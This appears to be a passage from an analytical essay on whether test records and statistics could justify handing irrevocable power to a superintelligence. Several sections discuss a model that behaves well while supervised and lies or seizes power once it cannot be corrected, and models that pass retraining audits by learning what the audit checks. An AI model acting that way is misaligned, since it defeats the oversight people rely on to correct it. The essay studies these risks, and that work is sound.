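where Δq is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe that the wait achieves, L is the loss in a catastrophe and C is the cost of waiting. Suppose a year's delay forgoes medical discoveries that would have saved 10 million lives, and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. The delay then saves lives on balance if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than one in 800. A year spent reducing the risk from 1% to 0.5% easily qualifies, while a year spent reducing it from one in 100,000 to one in a million does not.

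On these figures, a target of 10⁻¹² is stricter than the interests of people now alive would justify. Someone who also counts future generations could defend the target, because L would then be enormously larger. But anyone who thinks humanity faces another grave danger that only a superintelligence could remove would make C larger and reject the target.

The most important assumption, though, is that the benefits depend on giving up control. Medical research doesn't obviously require irrevocable power. If people can get most of the discoveries from a system they can still switch off, then waiting a year to make its power permanent would lead to far fewer than 10 million deaths, and even a small reduction in risk would justify the wait. The deaths caused by delay are therefore a much better argument for using AI under supervision than for ending the supervision.

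### A million copies

Aircraft manufacturers cannot build a million prototypes, but AI developers can run as many copies of a program as their computers allow. A million copies running for 3,000 hours each would log 3 billion hours in 125 days. If none failed, that would be enough to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 10⁻⁹ per hour. The running time required, which made such testing hopeless in 1993, therefore no longer rules it out by itself.

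Butler and Finelli concede that testers could establish extreme reliability for a system that seldom has to act but can be tested quickly. If it acted once a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at their target rate would fall from 1.14 million years to about 16 months. A superintelligence might make only a few decisions a day that could end in catastrophe, but a tenth of a second is too short to find out whether a decision about a power grid or a central bank was safe. Butler and Finelli expected slower systems to take longer to test.

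Testers can also concentrate simulation on dangerous situations. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation*, O'Kelly and colleagues (2018) sampled hazardous traffic more often than it occurs, then gave those samples less weight so that the estimated accident rate still applied to ordinary driving. This was 2 to 20 times faster than plain random simulation, and they report that it was 10 to 300 times faster per processor than driving on real roads. At 300 times, a thousand processors could simulate the equivalent of a billion hours of driving in 139 days. The reweighting works only if testers know how often each situation occurs in real use, which they can estimate for motorway traffic but hardly for open conversation.

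So developers could probably collect a very large number of hours. The 3/p bound, however, requires the runs to be independent. If every pair among N runs has correlation r, the variance of their average is

σ²[1 + (N − 1)r]/N

where σ² is the variance of a single run. An average over n independent runs has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal shows how many independent runs the N correlated ones are worth:

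N_eff = N/[1 + (N − 1)r]

This never exceeds 1/r, however large N becomes. With a correlation of 0.001, a million runs carry about as much information as 999 independent ones, and a billion runs carry about as much as 1,000. The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is a rule of thumb for runs without failures. When failures are rare, r is very nearly the chance that a second run fails, given that the first has failed. For 3 billion hours to count in full, this chance would have to be well below one in 3 billion.

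Runs become dependent in this way when the copies share circumstances as well as faults. If each copy met a fresh random selection of everything the system will ever face, a shared fault would cause failures in the tests at the same rate as in use. But a million copies running for 125 days still experience only 125 days of history. If a financial crisis occurs about once a decade, there is only about a 3% chance that one begins in that time. A fault that only a crisis would trigger would probably stay hidden throughout the test, then appear in every copy at once when a crisis came.

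Correlated failures also occur in practice. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 cases in which driverless cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode between late 2017 and late 2019. When failures occur independently at a steady rate, the variance of their count equals its mean. For the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, the variance was about twice the mean, and for those of its competitor Pony AI about three times, so their records provided roughly a half and a third as much evidence as a simple count suggested. Waymo's cars seemed to be improving on the simple count, but once the researchers allowed for the extra variance, they could not distinguish the improvement from chance.

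Agents built on language models can be much more alike than cars. In an experiment from *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. The correlation was about 0.92, so any number of copies given the same mission would provide barely more evidence than one. In some of the experiments the second agent worked from the first one's output, which could explain part of the overlap, but the overlap was also strong when the agents worked separately. Even the weakest correlation, between models from different vendors, was strong. These figures describe agents attempting the same mission. Copies working on different missions would add more evidence, so testers who have a million copies should give them a million different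 problems.

Letting different systems vote helps less when they tend to fail on the same inputs. If three programs each fail on 1% of inputs, the majority would be wrong on only about one input in 3,400 if the failures were independent, but still on 1% if the programs always failed together. Programs written by separate teams do tend to fail together, which Littlewood attributes to the teams making similar mistakes and to some inputs being hard for everybody.

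AI systems have the same problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared programs written by different coding agents. Of the 158 pairs for which a correlation between failures could be calculated, 87 had perfectly matching failures, while 50 showed no positive correlation. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 that every model got wrong, so no method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved them. A statistical model fitted to how often pairs of models failed together predicted only about half as many such problems. Some of the 17 may be due to mistakes in the answer key. Benchmarks do contain mistakes, and Rabanser and colleagues had to discard 24 of the 50 airline tasks in one of theirs. With this caveat, using different models helps, but multiplying their failure rates together does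 not show how much.

Frequent updates cut the total further. If the developers change the model every week and the count restarts each time, a million copies log 168 million hours between changes. With no failures, this supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That rate is low, but still about 18 times too high for aviation. Developers could stop updating a system before they test it, but they would then have to leave it unimproved for as long as they relied on the record.

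### A few common faults or many rare ones

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, uses two imaginary driverless cars to show that even a billion independent tests can leave a system almost as dangerous as it was before testing. He starts from a common rule that testing should last 3 to 10 times as long as the hoped-for interval between serious accidents. For an interval of 100 million miles, he assumes a test of a billion miles, which is about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

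The first car has 100 faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million miles. The second has 100,000 faults, each causing a failure once in 100 billion miles. If each mile counts as one demand, both cars fail once per million demands, and a passenger could not tell them apart.

Suppose the engineers repair every fault they see, and every repair works. A fault with rate λ stays hidden throughout a test of length T with probability e^(−λT). With K such faults, the expected failure rate after repairs is

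Kλe^(−λT)

In the first car λT is 10, so each fault would have come up about ten times, and the chance that a given fault stays hidden is about 1 in 22,000. The remaining failure rate is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per mile, or one failure in 22 billion miles. In the second car λT is 0.01, so the engineers find about 1% of the faults. They have repaired nearly a thousand faults, and the car now fails once in 1.01 million miles instead of once in a million.

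Engineers can tell the two cars apart with a good log. Suppose they leave the faults in place until the end of the test. Each car has then failed about 1,000 times, the first in 100 familiar ways and the second almost never in the same way twice. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good found that you can estimate the rate of failures from kinds not yet seen by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the length of the test. For the second car, this gives about 990 failures in a billion miles, which is almost exactly the rate that remains after repairs. The method helps with ordinary failures but not with catastrophes, because their count stays at zero until the first one happens.

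Real software seems to lie between the two cars. Littlewood reproduces a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only once in 5,000 years of running, which seems to resemble the second car. But in the first of the nine products studied, this rarest third would have caused less than 1% of the failures, while the most frequent 2% of faults would have caused about two thirds. Debugging such a program greatly improves its reliability at first, but at a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, only the rare faults matter.

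Open environments are probably worse than the IBM machines. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars learning that driverless cars meet too many rare situations to collect them all. Many of these situations combine ordinary things in an unusual way. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a stop sign's pole, a car should stop and then continue, but if a road worker is holding up the same sign on a pole, the car must stay stopped. Koopman adds that retraining a car on such a case may not correct its behaviour, so even assuming that every repair works is optimistic.

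Driverless taxi companies sensibly deal with rare faults by having a car request human help when it cannot resolve a situation. Giving a superintelligence irrevocable power would end that arrangement. A superintelligence might handle novelty far better than a car does, and could perhaps notice some of its own rare faults before they did harm, but testers could not confirm this by running more tests of the same kind.

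### Where today's systems stand

METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five. In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks.

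Sixteen hours is a remarkable capability, but the definition allows the model to fail every second time. Leaving aside how to score runs in which a model cheats, one can translate the horizon into a rough failure rate. If failures struck at a constant rate per hour of human work, a 50% chance of finishing 16 hours would mean a rate of

ln 2/16 ≈ 0.043 per hour

which is about 43 million times the aviation target. On the same assumption, the 80% horizon would be about five hours, and the model would complete 99.9% of tasks only if they took a person less than about 83 seconds. Real failures need not follow this pattern, which is one reason to measure the 80% horizon directly. And even the 80% horizon permits one failure in five.

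Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on repeated tasks and found small gains in reliability, mostly on customer service tasks and hardly any on general-assistant tasks. Recent models' estimates of their own chances of success were more accurate, and these models broke fewer rules. But agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

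The size of such tests limits what even a perfect score could establish. If all 130 attempts at the customer service tasks (26 tasks, five times each) were independent and successful, the 3/p bound would put the failure rate at no more than about 2.3%. But five attempts at the same task are far from independent, and 26 independent successes would only put the limit at about 11%. No benchmark of this size could distinguish a system that fails once in a hundred tasks from one that fails once in a billion.

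None of these figures measures how often an AI system causes a catastrophe. Nearly all the failures behind them are harmless: the agent gives a wrong answer or runs out of time. Pan and colleagues approximate risk as

R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

where the second factor is the average harm when a violation occurs. They note that harm from agents tends to be very uneven, with many trivial cases and a few catastrophic ones, so a high success rate is compatible with disaster. A low one is compatible with perfect safety, because an agent that cannot complete a task may still stop or ask a person.

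Two hypothetical agents each perform 10,000 tasks a day. Agent A fails on 20% of its tasks, always harmlessly. Agent B fails on only 1%, but one in a thousand of its failures is catastrophic, so it causes a catastrophe about every ten days. Agent B would score far higher than Agent A on a test of 1,000 tasks, and the test would have about a 1% chance of including a catastrophe.

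## Building confidence in stages from prior knowledge

Regulators certify new airliners without waiting 115,000 years for test results, because engineers who have examined the design already have reasons to think the software is sound. Testing then only has to show whether those reasons were mistaken.

An assessor can combine the two kinds of evidence by stating a prior confidence, the probability they give a claim before counting the test results, and then updating it with Bayes' theorem. A full calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could defend a belief that detailed. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn that assessors who pick a mathematically convenient curve add assumptions they cannot justify, and that these assumptions strongly affect the result when the tests produce few or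 no failures. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem by using only the prior beliefs the assessor can defend. It gives the least favourable conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

### The least favourable conclusion

In the simplest version, which Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) use in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, the assessor commits to a single number t, the probability that the system contains no fault that could cause a mishap. Otherwise, with probability 1 − t, it fails on each demand with some unknown probability p. After n demands without a failure, the chance of m more is at least

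min over p of [t + (1 − t)(1 − p)^(n+m)] / [t + (1 − t)(1 − p)^n]

The denominator is the chance that the system gets through the n demands of the test, and the numerator is the chance that it gets through those and the m demands that follow.

Suppose t is 0.5 and the future period is as long as the test, so m = n. If x stands for (1 − p)^n, the expression becomes (1 + x²)/(1 + x), which has a minimum of about 0.83 at x = √2 − 1 (about 0.41). An assessor who starts with even odds that the system is faultless can therefore be at least 83% confident that it will run without failure for another period as long as the test. Laplace's rule, which assumes no prior knowledge, gives 50%.

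With t = 0.95, the guaranteed confidence is about 96% even for a future period ten times as long as the test. In the worst case, a faulty system would have a 78% chance of passing the test and then only a 9% chance of surviving the period of use. This is the worst case because a much less reliable system would probably have failed the test, and a much more reliable one would probably survive the period of use.

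Bishop and colleagues tabulate how large t has to be for various claims.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | t needed for 90% confidence | t needed for 95% | t needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

An assessor can reach 95% confidence for short periods from a much weaker prior. For a period a hundred times as long as the record, the prior must already be nearly 95%, so the record adds almost nothing.

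Prior confidence can greatly reduce the testing needed, though not always by enough. Under the classical calculation, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than the average American driver. According to Bishop and colleagues, 69 million miles would suffice if the assessor were already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than the average driver.

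Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on the fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks and later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. The history includes some bad surprises. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. A superintelligence would have no earlier cases to count, so the prior would have to come from understanding the system itself.

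In the simplest version, a single failure also reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain why in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The failure rules out faultlessness, and because the assessor has made no claim about how often a faulty system might fail, the worst case is a system that nearly always fails. An assessor can avoid this by justifying a further belief, for instance that the failure rate is very probably below some small bound. Salako and Muhammad also give the amount of testing needed for a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will succeed. Starting from Laplace's assumption of ignorance, testers need 4,602 demands without a failure, or 9,229 if one of them fails. Under one conservative reading of the same assumption, they need 46,861 and 52,320 respectively.

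### Claims with no end date

A law of nature has no expiry date, and neither would irrevocable power. To see what a record contributes to such a claim, let m grow without limit. For any p above zero, (1 − p)^(n+m) shrinks to nothing, and the bound becomes the minimum of

t / [t + (1 − t)(1 − p)^n]

The least favourable p is now so close to zero that a faulty system would almost certainly have passed the test too. The denominator is then practically 1, so the bound is t. The guaranteed confidence that the system will never fail is therefore the same after a thousand or a trillion successes as it was before testing.

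The record would provide stronger evidence if the assessor could rule out very small nonzero failure rates. If every rate between zero and some value q were impossible, the bound would be t/[t + (1 − t)(1 − q)^n], which approaches 1 as n grows. With t = 0.5 and q at one in a million, 5 million successes would raise the guaranteed confidence from 50% to 99.3%. But ruling out those rates is itself a prior belief, and it is hard to defend. Zhao and colleagues point out that even with a long history of carefully verified systems, we could not tell which systems had no design faults and which had faults that almost never cause a failure. Koopman's imaginary car with 100,000 rare faults suggests how a complex system might come to have a very small but nonzero failure rate.

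The same limit applies to gravity. We could never drop enough cups to rule out a law that fails once in 10⁴⁰ drops. People dismiss that possibility because it doesn't fit anything else they know about physics, which is also a prior judgement. A claim that something will hold like a law therefore depends on prior judgement, whether the claim is about gravity or a machine.

A guarantee for eternity is arguably unnecessary, because a failure rate too small to matter within a billion years is as good as zero. Over a finite period the record does add to the confidence, but strict targets require a very long one. With t = 0.95, the formula requires about 19,000 years of failure-free running before it guarantees that the risk over the next year is no more than one in a million. Laplace's rule would require about a million years, so the prior reduces the testing roughly fiftyfold. Raising t from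 95% to 99.9% would cut the 19,000 years to about 370. At this level of strictness, a better reason to trust the design saves far more time than adding computers does.

### Short exposure first

In confidence bootstrapping, engineers first allow a system to be used for a short period, based on their prior confidence and some testing. If no mishaps occur, that period becomes evidence for allowing a longer one, so engineers don't need confidence in the system's whole working life at the start.

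Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which a fleet needs assurance for 10⁹ hours over its lifetime but will run for only 100,000 hours in its first year. With 95% prior confidence that the system is faultless, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing are enough to support that year at the 96% confidence worked out above. If the first year also passes without failure, the total is 110,000 failure-free hours, which supports another 1.1 million. Each failure-free stage multiplies the total by eleven, so it passes 10⁹ hours in the fifth stage.

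Before the first stage, the chance of getting through all five is at least 95%, even though each stage has a risk of about 4%. The risks don't add up to nearly 20% because each one includes the same uncertainty about whether the system has a fault at all.

Bishop and colleagues work out how fast a fleet may grow. They call the amount of future operation that the record supports the confidence horizon. If it is five times the past operation, a fleet of constant size that has run for one year can run for five more. A fleet that grows at a steady rate uses up its horizon faster. Its total operation increases with the square of time, so reaching k + 1 times as much operation takes √(k + 1) times as long, and the horizon in calendar time is

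(√(k + 1) − 1) × the time already elapsed

For k = 5 this is about 17 months. They also describe a cautious pilot with 80% prior confidence, 90% required confidence and k = 3. One vehicle runs in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. These 13 vehicle-months support another 39, which nine vehicles would use up in 4.3 months.

A fleet of AI copies can grow far faster than a fleet of cars. If 1,000 copies have run for a year and that record supports ten times as much operation, a million copies would complete that much in less than four days. Developers who wanted the protection of bootstrapping would have to add copies more slowly, which competition may discourage.

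### Who carries the early risk

Koopman has criticised this family of methods. In *SCSC Talk* (2022), he argues that bootstrapping from test exposure, arguing from "probably perfect" software and releasing updates in phases all put other road users at undue risk. The summary of his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), says more bluntly that such schemes "won't work the way you hope they will". His objection is partly moral, because if the doubt turns out to be justified, pedestrians who never agreed to an experiment could be hurt.

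Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Koopman objects to bootstrapping from miles alone but accepts it when it starts from justified prior confidence. They concede that early users face a greater risk than later ones, but think this is ethically sound as long as the risk is tolerable at every stage. Koopman's talk rejects "probably perfect" arguments by name, so he may agree with them less than they suggest.

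Koopman accepts early deployment in principle, but he would build confidence from the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers would test and improve their reasons for expecting safety as well as counting miles. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept that companies will probably have to decide with too little accident data. They would compensate with rigorous engineering, a strong safety culture and close attention to feedback after release. Both sides therefore base the decision to start on reasons other than the track record, and disagree mainly about how good those reasons must be before the public shares the risk.

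Good reasons to believe a system is faultless are hard to find for AI based on machine learning. Bishop and colleagues doubt that anyone could be substantially confident that a car's learned control functions are faultless, though a simple safety monitor that brakes for obstacles might justify such confidence. The alternative is to claim only that the failure rate is probably below some small bound. But in the worst case, the true rate equals the bound, so an assessor who started from a bound of one in 1,000 would still have to predict failures at that rate after a billion successes, unless other evidence justified a tighter bound.

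### When success lowers confidence

All these calculations assume that demands are independent, and a small doubt about this can turn a good record into evidence against the system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, modelled systems whose failures may come in clusters, as when a car makes several mistakes in a row after a sudden change in road conditions. They found that if the assessor doesn't start with enough confidence that the system is reliable enough, failure-free running eventually lowers that confidence.

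Two hypothetical systems show the effect. The good one fails on average once in 10,000 demands, and each demand is independent. The bad one fails on 10% of demands, but in streaks so long that if it succeeds at first, it succeeds for the whole test. An assessor starts out 90% confident that the system is the good one, and the first few successes raise this to 91%. But the good system has only a 37% chance of completing 10,000 demands without a failure, while the bad one has a 90% chance. The assessor's confidence therefore drops to 79% after 10,000 successes and to 6% after 50,000, by which point the good system would almost certainly have failed at least once.

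A system with no faults would also produce a perfect record. The prior matters again here, because if the assessor had given half of the original 90% to that possibility, confidence would level off at about 83% however long the run became. An AI agent whose conduct depended on a slowly changing condition, such as how closely people supervised it, could produce long streaks of this sort.

A record can also mislead because it contains too little detail. In 2026 Salako and Muhammad studied safety monitors that either allow a car's planned manoeuvre or intervene. A monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre, and some logs record only that a failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* shows that assessors who use such coarse logs may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even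 when they try to use them conservatively. Detailed logs can be difficult to compile, because if the car brakes and nothing happens, its engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking. Most current records of AI agents list tasks only as passed or failed, which is even coarser.

### Whether a record survives a new version

Software has an advantage in sameness, one of the six conditions, but only between updates. A car wears out, while a copy of a program can be identical to the original in every bit, and a simple calculation on the file can confirm it. Until one of them is updated, two copies of an AI model are almost as alike in this respect as two electrons.

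Safety standards already allow "proven in use" arguments, which treat a component's service history as evidence that it is fit for a new application. Zhao and colleagues mention such provisions in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, and in EN 50129, a railway standard. The argument is strongest for an unaltered component that will do the same work in the same surroundings. Bishop and colleagues attach a similar condition to their formulas, which hold with certainty only if neither the vehicle nor its use changes. They expect this to be realistic for a self-driving crane in a factory, but not for consumer cars whose makers keep upgrading them.

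Part of a system's track record can still count after the system changes. The failure rates before and after the change are both unknown, so the assessor states how confident they are that the new rate is no higher than the old one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a driverless car that moves to a milder area, where adverse situations make up 9% of scenarios instead of 14%. The assessor starts out 80% confident that the car fails at most once in 10,000 scenarios, and 90% confident that it will do no worse in the new area. After 200 failure-free scenarios there, the confidence that it meets a requirement of one failure in 1,000 is 84.4% if the old record is ignored. Also counting 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises this to 89.9%. Beyond that, the gain from more old evidence levels off at a limit that depends on the assessor's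 starting beliefs.

How much of an AI system's record still counts after a change therefore depends on the reasons for believing the new version is no worse. Correcting a spelling mistake in the user interface raises little doubt. Retraining raises much more, because it can alter all of a model's internal numbers at once, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers which behaviours have changed. A new tool doesn't change these numbers, but it changes what the model can do. If a model that has only summarised emails is given a tool for sending them, its record doesn't cover sending, however spotless it is. Long-term memory causes a subtler problem, because a system that learns from every conversation changes slightly after each one, even if its developers never release an update.

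Self-modification is the hardest case. If a superintelligence redesigned itself, people might be unable to check the new version and have to rely on the old one's assurance that it was no worse. That assurance could still have some value, because a system that people had good reason to trust, and that cared about the same things they did, would have its own motive for making its successor trustworthy. But this argument uses the old version's reliability to support the new version's, which is close to the fault that Lipton called self-certification. It also requires the old version to be good at verifying its successors, which a record of other work would not establish.

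Whether the new conditions are easier or harder also matters. In the car example, the confidence that performance would be no worse came from the move to a milder area. A superintelligence given more power would move to a harder setting, with larger consequences and fewer people able to correct it. Even if the people extending its power left its software unchanged, they would have little basis for saying that the old failure rate would still apply.

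### Retraining until the model passes

Developers test a model, find problems, retrain it and test it again. *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 proposal by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, builds a safety strategy around this cycle. Developers would back up an imperfect training process with several largely independent checks, or "bumpers", such as examining the model's internal workings, running adversarial tests and monitoring the model after release. If a check revealed signs of misalignment, they would return to an earlier point in training, change something and try again.

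A pass after several failed attempts is weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt, even if the test is the same. Suppose developers think their training method is equally likely to be sound, in which case 90% of the models it produces are well behaved, or unsound, in which case only 1% are. Their audit passes every well-behaved model and 10% of the others. If the first model passes, the chance that it is well behaved is 89%. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance that the second is well behaved is 50%. If two fail before one passes, the chance that the third is well behaved is 16%. The failures are evidence that the method is unsound, and an unsound method that runs often enough will eventually produce a bad model that passes the audit.

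This calculation assumes that retraining doesn't make bad models more likely to pass. If retraining raises their pass rate to 50%, even a pass on the first attempt would justify only about 63% confidence. The effect is strongest when developers train directly on the audit results, because a model can then improve its score by learning what the audit tests.

The bumpers approach has a reasonable defence. When a model fails an audit, good developers look for the cause rather than just training another model the same way. If they find the cause and remove it, the next model comes from a different and better method. With several independent checks, a bad model would have to pass more than one of them by chance. A few rounds of correction also select far less strongly for models that evade the checks than thousands of rounds of training against those checks would. The alternative is to release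 the first model whatever the audit shows, which is plainly worse.

How well the defence works depends on the diagnosis. Bishop and colleagues caution that attempts to repair a machine learning system may move its failure rate up and down without clearly improving it. Salako and Muhammad cite a stopping rule that allows for this. Testers make the more cautious assumption that a repair changed nothing, so they keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count instead of restarting it. AI developers could follow the same rule by publishing every failed attempt along with the final pass, and by keeping some checks out of training altogether. An outsider who sees only the final result can't tell how many attempts came before it.

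### The case for gradual deployment and its limit

Gradual deployment has produced some of the safest technologies. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak gives the example of aviation, which became steadily safer over some fifty years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect advanced AI to spread slowly too, because organisations take decades to change how they work and are slowest where mistakes could do serious harm. They think society will therefore have time to learn from early failures, and that policy should aim to make society resilient to them.

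Bloomfield and Rushby describe how this learning works in aviation. Rules require that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, so most faults show up first as incidents that everyone survives. Airlines report them, investigators look for the causes, and regulators order repairs. Regulators can also ground a whole fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. A statistical model by Peter Bishop suggests that finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the repairs are imperfect and the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

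Driverless taxis are a more recent example. In San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under a taxi operated by Cruise, which then dragged her several yards. Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, which Bloomfield and Rushby attribute partly to the company's poor initial response. The accident was dreadful for the victim, but the city could still take the cars off the road.

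This is a strong argument for introducing AI in stages. Small failures reveal faults that no laboratory test would have found, and they give developers reasons to change the design as well as a longer track record. Developers who withheld a powerful system until they had a theoretical guarantee would learn much less. Gradual deployment also exposes the system to real users and institutions, whose behaviour testers cannot easily simulate.

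This method only works if people survive the failures. Bloomfield and Rushby write that resilience, their name for recovering after an unsafe failure, is not directly applicable where the risks are existential or irreversible. They suggest using it in those cases to detect early warnings and near misses, so that people can impose controls before a system reaches a critical stage. That would help if the system's minor faults resembled its major ones, but a system that behaved well until others could no longer correct it would produce no near misses to detect.

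People could make the irreversible step gradual by permanently handing over one small thing, such as a single pension fund, then a second and a third, and watching what the system did with each. This would be better than handing over everything at once, because the losses would be permanent but bearable and people could learn from them. It would also reveal a system that abused small powers as readily as large ones. But at some point a transfer would give the system enough power to take the rest if it chose to, and nobody could try out that transfer beforehand. People might not even know which transfer it was, because that would depend on what the system could do with its existing powers, which a superintelligence would probably understand better than they did.

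## Whether reliability carries over to new circumstances

People who handed over power in small steps would have to judge before each step whether the good behaviour they had seen would continue in new circumstances. Variety in the tests, one of the six conditions, should help. But no set of tests covers every circumstance, and the results always fit more than one prediction about the untested ones.

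### Green and grue

In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem with an invented colour. Given some future time t, an object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before t, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, notes that the data support "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" equally as long as t lies in the future. Yet the two statements contradict each other about the first emerald a miner digs up after t.

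Hume asked what justifies projecting a past regularity into the future. Someone who accepts doing so still faces Goodman's riddle of which regularity to project, because the same observations fit countless regularities that lead to different predictions.

The fact that "grue" refers to a date and "green" does not is not enough reason to prefer "green", because it depends on which words people treat as basic. Suppose a community also had the word "bleen", for things that are blue if someone observes them before t and green otherwise. If its members took "grue" and "bleen" as their basic words, "green" would be the one that referred to a date, since it would mean grue before t and bleen afterwards. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner recounts Goodman's rather pessimistic conclusion that people prefer "green" only because it is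 entrenched in their habits of classification, and that those habits might be an accident of history.

For AI, the corresponding hypotheses are "the system acts as intended" (H) and "the system acts as intended until circumstance C occurs" (H_C). By Bayes' theorem, a record D changes the odds between them as follows:

P(H | D)/P(H_C | D) = [P(H)/P(H_C)] × [P(D | H)/P(D | H_C)]

If C has never occurred, both hypotheses give the record the same probability, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. An assessor who starts out thinking H twenty times as likely as H_C should still think so after a billion successes. Those successes count against many other hypotheses, such as that the system fails once in a thousand tasks, but not against H_C. For a superintelligence, C might be the moment when nobody can switch it off any more.

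### Arvan's argument

The philosopher Marcus Arvan used this riddle to argue that nobody can reliably align a language model's behaviour with human values in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, January 2025).

He first argues that a model could have learned any of an effectively infinite number of functions, because users can type almost anything and put it in almost any situation. He then argues that researchers have very limited evidence about which of these functions it did learn, because whether they watch its outputs or study its internal workings, they see it in only a tiny fraction of the possible situations.

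Arvan then uses Goodman's point that infinitely many misaligned functions fit any evidence as well as the aligned one does. His example is a model that tells the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lies to achieve its goals. That date has passed, but the argument works equally well with a later one. His last premise is that the situations missing from the evidence include the most important ones. No model has had power over humanity, so testers can only simulate that power and hope the results carry over.

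Arvan concludes from this that nobody can know whether a model has learned a misaligned version of its goals until it misbehaves. He also holds that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, because misaligned functions vastly outnumber aligned ones.

The premises are broadly right, and they support a modest version of the conclusion, such as the one in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026). The paper argues that passing increasingly strict tests may narrow the hypotheses that fit a model's behaviour but cannot narrow them to one, and that benchmarks measure only the compliance observable under a given testing regime.

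The claim about probability does not follow, because infinitely many alternatives can share a small total. An assessor might give 90% to the hypothesis that a system never turns bad, 5% to its turning bad in the first year, 2.5% to the second, and half as much again to each year after that. The infinitely many bad hypotheses then add up to 10%. To show that they deserve more, Arvan would need an argument about how likely each one is, not just how many there are. He could get the result by treating all possible functions as equally likely, but that assumption would undermine induction in general. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, lists "no free lunch" theorems according to which every method of induction performs equally well if all induction problems are equally likely. Someone who made that assumption would also have no reason to expect the next emerald to be green.

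A strict definition of alignment also makes impossibility results easier to prove. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defines a system as unaligned if it would commit even one violation on any possible input. This definition groups a system that would misbehave once, on an input nobody will ever type, with one that would seize power at the first opportunity. A commenter in the forum discussion *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible* concedes that permanent alignment is impossible in the limit, but adds that the eventual failure could come long after the heat death of the universe.

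Arvan proposes treating AI as societies treat people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. This may well be sensible for systems under supervision, but the deterrents stop working once nobody can apply them.

### What favours the simpler hypothesis

The same reasoning applies to gravity. The person who opened the forum discussion points out that gravity's record fits theories in which gravity stops working in 2027, in 2028, or in any later year. They think people can safely prefer the simplest theory of nature, but not the simplest theory of a language model, because learning algorithms can have complex unintended consequences.

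Physicists have several reasons for ignoring a law of gravity that stops holding on a certain date. The date is an extra number that isn't needed to explain any observation. Physicists also know of no mechanism by which a date could matter, and gravity is so closely tied to orbits, tides and the rate of clocks that it could hardly change without affecting them too. When they could think of a serious alternative to a law, they often devised a severe test for which the two gave different predictions. How far does each of these reasons apply to a trained network?

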